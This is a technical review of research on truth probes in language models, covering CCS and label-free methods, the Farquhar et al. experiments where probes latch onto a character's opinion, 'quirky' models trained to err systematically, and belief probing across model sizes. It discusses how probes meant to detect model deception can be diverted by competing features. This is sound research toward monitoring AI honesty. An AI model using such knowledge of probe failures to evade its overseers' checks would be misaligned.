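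Whether labelled probes transfer to negated statements is a separate question with a similar answer. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones across six topics. The probes beat chance on no topics for Llama-2-7B, four for both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and five for the Llama-3.1-70B base model. Beating chance is a weak test, and an AUROC near zero would mean that a probe separated true from false statements but labelled them the wrong way round.

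A feature can be easy to read without being very salient. In the Llama 3 model that Bürger and colleagues studied, $t_G$ separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, but the two main truth-related components accounted for only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations. Their share exceeded 60% only after the researchers subtracted each dataset's average and then averaged the true and false statements separately, a step that requires labels.

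On the same model, they trained probes on five topics and tested them on a sixth. CCS averaged 84.8% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs, while logistic regression averaged 94.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. CCS therefore achieved 78% of logistic regression's gain over chance (50%). It was somewhat less accurate than logistic regression and much less consistent between runs, on statements nearly as simple as those of Marks and Tegmark.

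### What simple statements leave out

The choice of statements also determines which other features can obscure truth in the activations. Marks and Tegmark restricted their number comparisons to numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine. When the range started at one, number size dominated the top principal components. Even if a model spaced numbers evenly, increasing the width of the range from 48 to 98 would multiply the variance due to number size by more than four. The variance due to truth would stay the same, so truth would be less salient even though the model had not changed.

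They made other choices with the same effect. Each dataset had a single topic and sentence pattern, and they subtracted its average activation. They also read activations at the full stop. When they used the last word instead, statements ending in "China" sometimes clustered together whether or not they were true. A mixed collection of ordinary text would still contain these differences.

Contrast pairs would cancel many of them, but not a person's opinion. In these datasets, as in those of Burns and colleagues, the popular answer is nearly always the true one, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from what people commonly believe. Some of the increase in salience with model size may therefore reflect common belief rather than truth.

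Zou and colleagues found LAT directions with ordinary prompts, then tested them on prompts in which the user suggested an answer. On TruthfulQA, the effect of model size depended on which token they read. At the last token, accuracy fell by 16 points at 7B, 12 at 13B and 6 at 70B, so the largest model looks the most robust. At the middle piece of the word "truthfulness", the losses were about 1, 0 and 4 points, which makes the 70B model look the least robust. On ARC, the losses at the last token showed no clear trend with size.

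A label-free method fitted to a mixture of tasks might also have no single truth direction to find, even if the tasks' own directions partly overlap. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that labelled probes for different tasks mostly point in different directions and transfer only when their directions are similar. Its threshold for "near-orthogonal" is a cosine below 0.5, which allows angles as small as 60 degrees, so some of these directions may still overlap substantially.

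The way models learn to represent truth could make opinions compete with it more strongly in ordinary text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and only later separated true from false along a linear direction, which helped it predict what came next. When writers have consistent but mistaken views, representing what each writer believes would help a model predict their text in the same way.

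## December 2023: probes that find a character's opinion, at 11 and 70 billion parameters

In a companion post to their December 2023 paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues describe trying to build a deception detector that would compare what CCS read from a model's activations with the claims in the model's output. The detector did not work well enough, and the paper gives their reasons. They prove two theorems about the CCS loss and report several experiments in which label-free probes found something other than the right answer, such as the opinion of a fictional character called Alice. The models had 11 and 70 billion parameters, so the results bear on the worry that larger models have more features that these probes could find instead of truth.

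### A perfect loss for any yes-no property

Let $h$ be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It might mark the questions whose right answer is "Yes", or the questions that mention an animal, or it might just record a series of coin flips. Now take a probe that outputs $p_i^+ = h(q_i)$ and $p_i^- = 1 - h(q_i)$. Its consistency and confidence terms are

$$\left[h(q_i) - \bigl(1 - (1 - h(q_i))\bigr)\right]^2 = 0, \qquad \min\{h(q_i),\, 1 - h(q_i)\}^2 = 0$$

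The confidence term vanishes because one of the two numbers is always 0. The averaged prediction is $h(q_i)$, so the probe answers every question according to the rule and has the lowest possible loss. Farquhar and colleagues prove this as their first theorem. For 1,000 questions there are $2^{1000}$ such rules, and the loss is the same for all of them, including the one that corresponds to truth. A real probe ends in a sigmoid, so it never outputs exactly 0 or 1, but outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 already give a loss of only 0.0001.

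The second theorem covers probes that are less than perfectly confident. Given any probe and any rule $g$, we can construct a new probe that keeps the original's outputs wherever its answer agrees with $g$. Where the answer disagrees, the new probe replaces $p_i^+$ with $1 - p_i^+$ and $p_i^-$ with $1 - p_i^-$. It has the same loss as the original, but all its answers follow $g$ (ignoring exact ties at 0.5).

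To prove this, it is enough to look at one flipped question. The quantity inside the consistency term was $p_i^+ + p_i^- - 1$ and becomes $1 - p_i^+ - p_i^-$, which has the same square. The averaged prediction $\tilde{p}$ becomes $1 - \tilde{p}$, so the answer reverses. That leaves the confidence term, which is why the theorem needs the symmetric version of the loss. The pair of outputs from the first worked example, 0.9 and 0.2, becomes 0.1 and 0.8:

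| Outputs | Averaged prediction | Consistency | Original confidence | Original loss | Symmetric confidence | Symmetric loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 and 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The original confidence term is small only when an output is near 0, so flipping this pair lowers the loss from 0.05 to 0.02. The symmetric term is also small when an output is near 1. Flipping only reorders the four numbers it compares, so the loss stays at 0.02.

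The original CCS loss has the same problem. Swapping the two outputs also reverses the answer without changing that loss, so a similar proof works with swaps instead of flips.

Neither theorem shows that training would find such a probe. CCS learns one direction and one offset for the whole dataset, and a linear function of the activations may be unable to reproduce a given list of coin flips. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the probe CCS learns depends on inductive biases, which could come from the prompt, the optimiser or the model. So the theorems refute one argument for CCS, that its loss singles out truth, but they don't predict what CCS will find in practice. They matter more for models with wide activations, where a linear probe can fit more of these rules.

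### Three models and 50 runs

The experiments used T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had also tested; T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned version of T5-11B (trained further on tasks phrased as instructions); and Chinchilla-70B, a decoder-only model from March 2022. The activations came from the encoder's output for both T5 models and from layer 30 of 80 for Chinchilla.

Each experiment changes only the prompt, comparing a default version with an altered one. On each version, the researchers fitted CCS, the principal-component method and k-means, along with a probe trained on labels and an untrained random probe. They ran every method with 50 random seeds and plotted all the runs. For CCS, the runs differ only in the probe's starting weights.

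They scored the probes against both the right answers and the feature they had planted. The second score can show whether a probe that misses the right answers has learned the planted feature instead.

### Banana and Shed

The simplest planted feature was a random word. The default prompt gave a film review, followed by a sentence stating that its sentiment was positive or negative. The altered version added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half, regardless of the review. Both texts in a contrast pair got the same word.

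On Chinchilla, all three label-free methods scored well with the default prompt but fell to 50% with the altered one. With the altered prompt, the principal component and k-means predicted the random word with high accuracy. Many CCS runs predicted it with 100% accuracy, while the others apparently predicted neither the sentiment nor the word.

The same words had a different effect on the DBpedia dataset, where the task is to pick a text's topic from two choices. The right answer lay along Chinchilla's first principal component and the random word along the second. The principal component method and k-means did well on the right answers, while CCS sometimes found one feature and sometimes the other. Since the model and the words were the same in both cases, which feature stood out more must have depended on the task.

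T5-11B behaved much like Chinchilla on film reviews and BoolQ's yes-no questions, but with lower accuracy. All the label-free methods were near chance on DBpedia. The instruction-tuned T5 was more resistant to the random word, though some of its CCS runs still found it.

It is odd that the word could matter at all. Both texts of a pair end in "Banana" or both end in "Shed", so the difference between them should cancel the word. One reader of the companion post objected that a probe that simply detected "Banana" would give both texts the same output and so have a high loss. One of the researchers replied that the probe detects a combination of the random word and the answer word. Let $w_i$ be $+1$ for "Banana" and $-1$ for "Shed", let $\ell$ be $+1$ for the text that ends in "positive" and $-1$ for the other, and let $s_i$ be $+1$ if the review is positive and $-1$ if it isn't. Suppose the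 activation is

$$\phi = c_i + w_i d + \ell a + \ell s_i t + \ell w_i e$$

Here $c_i$ again stands for what the two texts share, $d$ encodes the random word, $a$ the answer word, $t$ whether the answer is right, and $e$ the combination. Mean subtraction removes $a$. Taking the difference within the pair removes $c_i$ and $d$, and leaves

$$2 s_i t + 2 w_i e$$

This is the toy model from the start of the report, with a random word in place of a person's opinion. The principal component again follows whichever of $t$ and $e$ is longer. Correctness is itself a combination of the review's sentiment and the answer word, so the researcher saw no obvious way to remove $e$ by further normalisation without also removing $t$. (*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* later proposed one.)

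The explanation requires models to represent combinations of features that seem to have no use. The reader thought this very unlikely and tried to refute it on Llama-2-13B, using statements that began with "Alice:" or "Bob:" and sometimes contained "not". But linear probes could detect almost perfectly whether a statement contained exactly one of "Alice" and "not". They couldn't on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. Someone else ran a similar test on a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, where probes exceeded 75% accuracy only in the last layer and at one stage of training. A probe can reach 75% without any such combination by checking whether either feature is present. Perhaps very small models have fewer of these combinations, so label-free probes have fewer ways to go wrong on them, but the two tests used unrelated models, so something other than size may explain the difference.

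### Alice states her opinion

Adding "Banana" is artificial, but real datasets may contain patterns that nobody has noticed, such as every question beginning with "What" or "Why". Farquhar and colleagues next tried a more natural distraction. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. A sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive" followed the review, with her view chosen at random. The prompt then asked "What do you think?" and ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative".

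On Chinchilla, all the label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment of the review. The CCS runs no longer split into two groups. The activations formed two main clusters by Alice's opinion, and within each cluster the reviews separated less prominently by sentiment, so truth was still present but was no longer the most salient feature. The same happened at other layers of Chinchilla, so the choice of layer 30 did not cause it.

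The researchers then varied how many times Alice stated her view, from zero to seven. One mention was enough for the probes on Chinchilla and T5-11B to find her opinion. On the instruction-tuned T5, this took several mentions, with sentences such as "She says it's clearly positive". Even with five mentions, the CCS runs on that model tended to split between the two features. The results were similar on BoolQ and DBpedia.

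Farquhar and colleagues point out in a footnote that the probes may not be detecting what Alice believes. Her stated view and the candidate answer use the same two words, so a feature that only registers whether the words match would give exactly the same results. In the formula above, $w_i$ would be $+1$ when Alice's word is "positive", and $\ell w_i$ is $+1$ exactly when her word matches the candidate answer. A model could compute this without representing Alice as a person with views. If she had said that she would gladly watch the film again, a probe that relied on matching words should no longer work.

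Another possible explanation is that the probe finds the answer that the text makes likely. The prompt says that everyone copies Alice's answers and then asks for another answer, so a reader who believed it would expect Alice's word next, whatever the review was like. This could help explain why the instruction-tuned model was harder to divert, since instruction tuning rewards a model for answering the question and not just for continuing the text plausibly.

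The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a label-free probe can miss the truth when a competing feature is prominent, but weaker evidence that models represent simulated characters' beliefs in the same way as truth. The argument about many truth-like features depends on the second claim.

### Alice avoids the word "company"

The third experiment removed the matching words. The task was again to choose between two topics for a text. The prompt began with three examples that Alice had answered. In the default version, she was always right. In the altered version, she was an anti-capitalist who answered wrongly whenever the right answer was "company", and the prompt said that she would do so again in the next example. The prompt then gave a fourth text without her answer.

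Half of the test questions were about companies. A probe that tracked Alice's opinion perfectly would be wrong on all of these and right on all the others, so it would score 50% overall. To detect such a probe, the researchers chose its sign using only the non-company questions and reported scores for the two halves separately.

On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS runs followed Alice's opinion on the company questions but did relatively well on everything else. The other runs identified the topics correctly. In a later talk about the work of Farquhar and colleagues, Vikrant Varma also said that about half of the runs followed Alice. The principal component and k-means methods remained highly accurate even on the company questions, although a plot of the activations showed four clusters, divided by the right answer and by whether the topic was a company.

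A likely explanation for these results is that Alice's answers and the correct ones both separated the questions cleanly enough for a low CCS loss, and the starting weights determined which set a run found. The principal component has no starting weights, and it probably matched the correct answers because truth had somewhat more variance. The idea that label-free methods find whatever is most prominent doesn't easily explain the results, because if Alice's answers had been more prominent than the correct ones, the principal component should have matched them too.

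The split between runs is a problem for anyone who trains one probe and trusts it, but less of a problem for Burns's plan of listing the candidates. Repeated runs turned up two features, and one of them was the truth. A researcher with no labels could see that the runs disagreed about companies but couldn't tell which group of runs to believe.

The result did not appear in the other two models. T5-11B couldn't do the basic task. Its CCS probes scored about 60% on the non-company questions with either prompt and much better on the company ones, apparently because they had mostly learned to recognise companies and could not tell the other thirteen topics apart. The instruction-tuned T5 stayed accurate on both kinds of question with both prompts. Farquhar and colleagues thought this was largely luck, because the correct answer was the most prominent grouping in its activations but company versus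 non-company came second. They suspected that repeating Alice's view would divert this model as well, but didn't try it.

### The wording of the prompt

The fourth experiment, which had no planted feature, used TruthfulQA prompts that asked whether a given answer was true or false. One altered prompt began with instructions to a "Professor Smith" to interpret each question literally, research it carefully and avoid common myths. Another gave the same instructions without mentioning the professor.

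On Chinchilla, the label-free methods did poorly with the default prompt and better with either set of instructions. The principal component method and k-means improved most. The instructions without a professor also helped, so the gain did not depend on naming a character. On T5-11B, the methods were mostly at chance whatever the prompt. On the instruction-tuned T5, the differences were less systematic, though k-means did clearly better with the professor prompt.

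Farquhar and colleagues argue that such instructions shouldn't affect a method that detects knowledge, because they don't change what the model knows. But a model may know an answer without working it out while it reads, and an instruction to be careful could make it work the answer out. The methods' higher scores would then be justified, and the ceiling set using labels should rise too.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* reports the numbers that this argument needs, for the decoder-only model Mistral-7B and a different collection of true and false claims. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

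| Method | Default | Literal instructions | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled probe | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Principal component | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |

The ceiling was the same with all three prompts, but the ceiling share of CCS rose from 52% to 74% with the literal instructions and to 84% with the professor, and that of the principal component rose from 52% to 94%. At least on this model, the instructions made truth more salient without changing how readable it was. This supports the conclusion of Farquhar and colleagues, because a researcher without labels has no principled way to choose among the three prompts. The wording of one prompt can also change a ceiling share by over 40 points, which is more than most differences between models in this literature.

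### Whether CCS and the principal component find the same thing

In the last experiment, the researchers asked how often CCS and the principal-component method give the same answer. If two methods have accuracies $a$ and $b$ and make independent errors, they should agree on a fraction

$$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

of the questions. For two methods with 90% accuracy, this is 82%. The observed agreement, averaged over ten CCS runs, was higher than this formula predicts in every case. The principal component makes no use of the consistency rule, so Farquhar and colleagues concluded that the rule does little in CCS. Scott Emmons had reached the same view from the original results, where the principal component was about 97–98% as effective.

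Agreeing more often than independent errors would predict is a low standard, however. Suppose 10% of the questions are so confusing that every probe gets them wrong, and the rest are easy. Any two probes would then have 90% accuracy and agree on every question, even if their losses had nothing in common. The experiment on companies is more informative, because almost half of the CCS runs followed Alice's opinion but the principal component did not. In the companion post, Farquhar and colleagues report that k-means did roughly as well as CCS on Chinchilla, often with a higher average and always with much less variation between runs. That is a good reason to prefer k-means, but it doesn't show that the methods always find the same feature.

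Five of the researchers were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to directly help put alignment strategies into practice, and 70% confident that the same was true of label-free consistency methods in general. They named three things that would change their minds: a demonstration that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from the knowledge it simulates, a loss function with a strong reason to expect it to find the model's own knowledge, and an objective way to check whether that knowledge is among the features a method has found. They admitted that they had no solid empirical evidence against the view that there are only a few truth-like features.

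### Does this support the worry about scale?

Read from left to right, the next table might suggest that the largest model is the easiest to divert.

| Test | T5-11B | T5-11B with instruction tuning | Chinchilla-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word, film reviews | Diverted | More resistant; some CCS runs diverted | Diverted |
| One stated opinion | Diverted | Mostly not; diverted after repetition | Diverted |
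| Implied opinion about companies | Could not do the basic task | Stayed accurate | Almost half of CCS runs diverted; other methods accurate |
| Instructions on TruthfulQA | Near chance with any prompt | No systematic effect | Better with instructions |

But only the comparisons with Chinchilla vary model size, and they also vary the design, the training and the layer. The researchers also trained Chinchilla's CCS probes with a learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.01.

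Even if one ignores all this, T5-11B and Chinchilla differ less than you would expect from their sizes. A single stated opinion diverted the probes on both, and so did the random words on film reviews. In the two tests where they differ, T5-11B was a poor basis for comparison because its probes didn't find the right answer even without Alice's opinion to divert them. A test like this tends to make larger models look worse, since a model that can't do the task will always look unaffected by the distraction.

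The two T5 models are the most closely matched in the study and are the same size. Instruction tuning made the probes harder to divert with random words or a stated opinion, and it was associated with high accuracy on the task about companies. The most clearly explained difference between models therefore comes from instruction tuning rather than size. One reader of the companion post offered a possible reason. He argued that a model trained only to predict text, like Chinchilla, represents only various writers and has no separate knowledge of its own to find. Instruction tuning might give it one default character whose answers are usually right. The study included no instruction-tuned model of 70 billion parameters, so it can't show whether tuning offers the same protection at a larger size.

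*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* repeated the experiments on decoder-only models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. Random words were as harmful as before. With them, CCS on Mistral-7B scored 53% on film reviews, while a labelled probe scored 94%. A stated opinion did less harm than Farquhar and colleagues had found, though it was still a problem on several models. On Mistral-7B it lowered CCS's score to 56%, compared with 85% for a labelled probe. Only a few of the CCS runs found Alice's opinion, and the rest found neither her opinion nor the truth. The principal component did better than CCS, at 68%.

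The experiment on companies did not replicate. On three of these models, CCS remained highly accurate despite Alice's dislike of capitalism. This difference from Chinchilla is what one would expect if the worry about scale were correct, because representing an implied opinion takes more understanding than representing a stated one, so a small model might miss an opinion that a large one represents. But the difference may not be due to size. The small models were mostly newer than Chinchilla and came from other developers, and the probes mostly read a layer three quarters of the way through the network. The original effect could also be fragile, since it appeared on one model, with one prompt, in one of three label-free methods.

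Farquhar and colleagues thought a more capable model might show more. They considered it moderately likely that they had failed to find the beliefs of political groups because Chinchilla wasn't powerful enough to detect the pattern in the statements. They considered a bug in their code about as likely, and thought it more likely that the probes had found no stable direction at all.

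## 2023 and 2024: how models of different sizes hold the beliefs of several characters

In the experiments with Alice's opinions, the only information about Alice was a few sentences in the prompt. A team from EleutherAI and the University of Washington instead trained characters into models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, so the team knew which sets of answers the activations might contain. Other groups used short stories in which a character holds a false belief, and measured how well probes trained on labelled data could read that belief from models of different sizes. Both kinds of study test whether larger models represent more people's beliefs, which is the premise behind the worry about scale.

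### Alice is right and Bob is wrong

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight decoder-only models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contains Bob. Six are Pythia models, all trained on the same public dataset, with 410 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters. The other two are Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. The team fine-tuned each model separately on each of 12 datasets, which gave 96 "quirky" models.

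Bob's errors follow a simple rule in each dataset. In arithmetic, he accepts a result whose first digit is one too high. He treats the largest city in a region as its capital, and he accepts any author with the right first name. His answers are sometimes correct, for example when the largest city is also the capital.

Four of the datasets, including the one on capitals, use questions of the form "Does Bob think that ...?" If Bob mistakes the largest city for the capital, the literally correct answer matches his mistaken belief, but the scoring counts it as false. On these datasets, a probe that appears to track Bob's beliefs may therefore be tracking the truth of the sentence it was given. The arithmetic prompts don't have this problem because they state a sum and end with the character's name.

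Mallen and colleagues fitted seven kinds of linear probe, of which only CCS and CRC are fitted without labels. They fitted each kind on every layer, then chose the earliest layer where the probe did almost as well as the best one on held-out questions of the same kind. They preferred early layers because probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth. Choosing the layer this way requires labels, and so does deciding which end of a CCS or CRC probe's scale means "true".

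The main test fits a probe on Alice's easy questions (the easiest quarter of each dataset) and applies it to Bob's hard ones (the hardest quarter). This setup imitates a situation in which people can check only simple answers and the model is unreliable on the rest.

### The performance gap recovered

To score the probes, Mallen and colleagues used the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

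The ceiling comes from a probe that they trained with correct labels on the last layer in Alice's contexts. The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's contexts, but scored against the truth. On hard questions, the average ceiling was 0.87 and the average floor 0.53. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, had an AUROC of 0.79, so it recovered

$$\frac{0.79 - 0.53}{0.87 - 0.53} \approx 0.76$$

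of the gap, or 0.75 with unrounded numbers.

This measure resembles the ceiling share but has a different zero point. A probe scores zero if it does no better on the truth than a probe trained to imitate Bob, whose AUROC can be well below chance. For squaring numbers, the floor was 0.26 and the ceiling 0.82, so random guessing would have recovered 43% of the gap. The ratio is meaningless when the floor and ceiling nearly coincide, as they did on the authors dataset, where CCS scored −14.59. The team therefore averaged the AUROC values over datasets before taking the ratio.

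The next table shows the average results on Bob's hard questions. The AUROC values for CCS and CRC are calculated from the reported PGR.

| Method | PGR, fitted on Alice's easy questions | AUROC | PGR, fitted on all contexts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| CRC, principal component | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.75 | 0.79 | – | – |

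With Alice's easy questions, both label-free methods recovered more than half of the gap, and their predictions rarely switched to matching Bob's answers. Their performance on Bob's questions depended closely on their performance on Alice's, whereas some labelled probes did well on Alice's questions but failed on Bob's.

The right-hand columns are more relevant to why researchers want label-free methods. Since CCS and CRC don't need answers, a researcher could fit them on every question, including those that nobody can check. When Mallen and colleagues did this, both methods got much worse. They concluded that the methods "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised" and are useful because they tend to find features that hold across contexts.

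### Why more data made the probes worse

A supervised probe on the last layer could still read the truth in Bob's contexts, with an AUROC of 0.862 compared with 0.867 in Alice's. The drop must therefore come from other content in the data.

The toy model of paired differences suggests two possible causes. Let $s_i$ stand for the right answer, $r_i$ for the answer that the named character gives, and $w_i$ for the name, with $+1$ for Alice and $-1$ for Bob. On a mixture of both characters' questions, the difference within a pair is roughly

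$$2 s_i t + 2 r_i u + 2 w_i e$$

Here $t$ and $u$ are the directions for truth and for the character's answer, and $e$ is a direction for the combination of name and answer word. On Alice's questions alone, $r_i$ always equals $s_i$, so the first two terms always point the same way. Mean subtraction removes the third term, which is constant. Once Bob's questions are included, $u$ can be distinguished from $t$, and the name acts like "Banana" and "Shed" in the experiment with random words.

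The results for subtraction problems help distinguish these two causes. The floor was 0.37 and the ceiling 0.90, so a PGR of 0.10 for CCS fitted on all contexts corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.42. This is below chance, so the probe tended to rate Bob's wrong answers as true. The name can't explain this, because every test question had the same name. On squaring problems, however, CCS did as well when fitted on all contexts (0.69) as when fitted on Alice's easy questions (0.68). Which feature was most prominent seems to have depended on the task, as it did with the random words on Chinchilla.

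Bob's contexts probably account for much of the drop, but they may not account for all of it, because fitting on all contexts also added hard questions, which the models know less about. In a separate test, the team fitted probes on Alice's questions of every difficulty and applied them to Bob's. CCS and CRC both recovered 0.66 of the gap.

### Mixing the wording

All the results so far used one prompt template per dataset. For Mistral-7B, Mallen and colleagues also tried a random mixture of ten or more templates that differed in style and syntax. In a third version, they wrapped varied texts in a standard frame ending with the question "Is the statement factually correct?" The table gives the PGR on Bob's hard questions.

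| Method and fitting data | One template | Mixed templates | Standard frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS, Alice's easy questions | 0.67 | −0.01 | 0.52 |
| CCS, all contexts | 0.23 | −0.05 | 0.39 |
| CRC, Alice's easy questions | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| CRC, all contexts | 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.67 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.65 |

With mixed templates, the label-free methods recovered almost nothing, although the labelled probe did nearly as well as before. A feature that distinguishes the templates can combine with the answer word in the same way as a name or a random word, and mixing ten templates creates many such features. Logistic regression learns from the labels to ignore these features.

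The standard frame recovered most of the loss. It raised CRC's score on all contexts to 0.67, slightly above that of the labelled probe fitted on easy questions. Like the template in linear artificial tomography, the frame seems to make truth more salient, even when Bob's name is in the prompt.

These numbers come from a single model, so they can't show an effect of size. But changing only the templates raised CRC's recovery from 7% to 98% of the labelled probe's, so an effect of size would have to be large to stand out from the effect of templates.

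### What the scaling curve averages over

Across the eight models, the PGR rose with the capability of the base model. That is encouraging for probing in general, but the curve is an average over all seven methods, and five of them use labels. Suppose the labelled methods each gained 0.20 between the weakest and the strongest model, while CCS and CRC each lost 0.10. The average would still rise, by

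$$\frac{5 \times 0.20 - 2 \times 0.10}{7} \approx 0.11$$

Mallen and colleagues don't report label-free scores for each model size, but they do report them for Mistral-7B in the template experiment. Mistral-7B was probably among the most capable of the eight models. With one template, CCS scored 0.67 on it and CRC scored 0.59, while both averaged 0.54 across all the models. The best labelled probe also scored higher on Mistral-7B, at 0.87 against an average of 0.75. CCS reached 77% of that probe's score on Mistral-7B, slightly more than the 72% it reached on average, and CRC reached 68%, slightly less than its average of 72%. So label-free scores were higher on Mistral-7B mainly because truth was easier to read from its activations. However, Mistral-7B is smaller than the largest Pythia model, so this comparison concerns capability more than size.

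### Two characters or thousands

Before running the experiments, the team considered several ways a model might store characters' knowledge. One possibility was that the activations contain a character's answers only when the prompt names that character. Another was that they always contain every character's answers. A third, which the team called the "chameleon" hypothesis, was that the model always represents the truth, or the view of some typical character, and adjusts its output to fit whoever is speaking.

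Probes trained to predict Alice's answers kept predicting them when the prompt named Bob. Probes trained on Bob's answers also failed to predict the model's output when the prompt named Alice. The fine-tuned models apparently represented both sets of answers, at least in the middle layers, whichever character the prompt named.

This is an example of two truth-like features that persist without a reminder in the prompt, which Burns had expected to be rare. But the training involved only two characters, and each determined the correct output on half of the material. Mallen and colleagues think it implausible that an ordinary base model has a "Jennifer Aniston" feature that is active in most contexts. They propose measuring the "persona capacity" of the activations by fine-tuning models on more characters and varying how often each appears. If that capacity grows with size, larger models would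 contain more candidates for label-free methods to find. The experiments with Alice and Bob don't measure this capacity, because they used the same number of characters at every size.

### What a character in a story believes

Psychologists use false-belief stories to test whether children understand other people's beliefs. In one story from BigToM, a collection written to test language models, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Unless Noor sees the swap, she still believes that the pitcher contains oat milk.

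| Noor sees the swap | Statement | True | Noor believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | Yes |

Over the four cases, truth and Noor's belief are uncorrelated, unlike truth and popular opinion in most of the datasets used with CCS.

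Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave Mistral-7B-Instruct such stories, each followed by a statement. They used labelled data to train probes on the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Probes on many heads accurately predicted whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting whether the protagonist believed it, but those on some heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. For a few heads, a single four-way probe could predict both properties together.

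The model itself answered correctly 95% of the time when the protagonist had seen the event, but only 33% of the time when she had missed it and so held a false belief. Shifting the activations along the probe direction for "the protagonist believes it, but it is false" raised the false-belief score from 33% to 66%, while shifting them along a random direction left it unchanged. This suggests that the probes had found something the model can use but normally used little.

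### Size, training and fine-tuning

In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) repeated the probing on 12 decoder-only models: five sizes of Pythia (70 million to 12 billion parameters), a fine-tuned version of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, and the base and chat versions of all three Llama 2 sizes. Each probe was a logistic regression on one layer's activations at the last token.

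It was easy to tell from the activations whether the statement was true, at every model size. Accuracy was 95% even for the smallest Pythia model and close to 100% for larger models. This may not require much understanding, because the swap happens in both versions of Noor's story, so the true statement always names the milk mentioned last.

Noor's belief matches the truth if she saw the swap and is the opposite if she didn't, so a linear probe works only if the model has already combined the two facts. Accuracy at the best layer rose clearly with size, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters among the base models of each family and roughly linearly among the Llama 2 chat models. Choosing the best layer slightly favours the larger models because they have more layers.

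Training mattered about as much as size. Probes reached about 80% accuracy on Llama-2-13B but only about 60% on Pythia-12B, which is nearly as large. Bortoletto and colleagues think this is because Llama 2 was trained on almost seven times as many tokens. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by up to 29 points on Llama-2-7B and 26 points on Pythia-6.9B. The fine-tuned Llama model did better than the 13B base model, and the fine-tuned Pythia model did about as well as the 12B base model. At 70B, fine-tuning hardly helped. Someone comparing a small base model with a large chat model would therefore attribute much of the effect of fine-tuning to size.

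Two controls address the worry that probes on wider activations can fit anything. When the researchers shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to chance at every size. When they kept only the largest 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 principal components of the activations, they could usually recover most of the accuracy with a small fraction of the dimensions. A belief that needed 100 components would be structured and real, but a label-free method that uses only the first component could easily miss it.

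Accuracy in reading the protagonist's belief also depended on the prompt. It fell when the researchers added ten random tokens or an unrelated second statement and, to their surprise, when the prompt specified that the statement referred to the end of the story. It rose when the story stated outright what Noor believed at the start. Accuracy on the truth of the statement stayed at around 95% or higher throughout. If readings of a character's belief depend this much on wording, a label-free probe that picks up a competing feature instead of truth with one prompt may not do so with another.

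The models' answers improved at a larger model size than their activations did. On false-belief stories, the base Llama 2 models answered 44% correctly at 7B and at 13B, then 87% at 70B. The protagonist's belief was therefore fairly readable from the 13B model's activations, even though the model didn't use it to answer. Judging the model only by its output would lead to the conclusion that it had no such competing feature.

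*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière and Jones, 2026) followed Pythia and Olmo2 models through training, studying their answers rather than their activations. The models did better than chance on false-belief stories only if they had enough parameters and enough training, and this ability appeared fairly late. Fine-tuning helped most when the story left the false belief implicit. But the models still mixed up the characters. When asked about an agent who always knows where an object is, the 13-billion-parameter Olmo2 gave answers that depended on what a different agent knew.

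A character's belief is easier to read from larger models, at least when the story is about that character, so the premise holds in a limited form. None of these studies counts how many people's beliefs a model represents together, and none fits a probe without labels.

### Truth directions that depend on the context

The truth value of a statement can also depend on what comes before it. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) studies how truth probes respond to preceding sentences. It uses two sizes of one family, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, and includes a label-free method, so its tables allow one of the few direct comparisons of ceiling shares.

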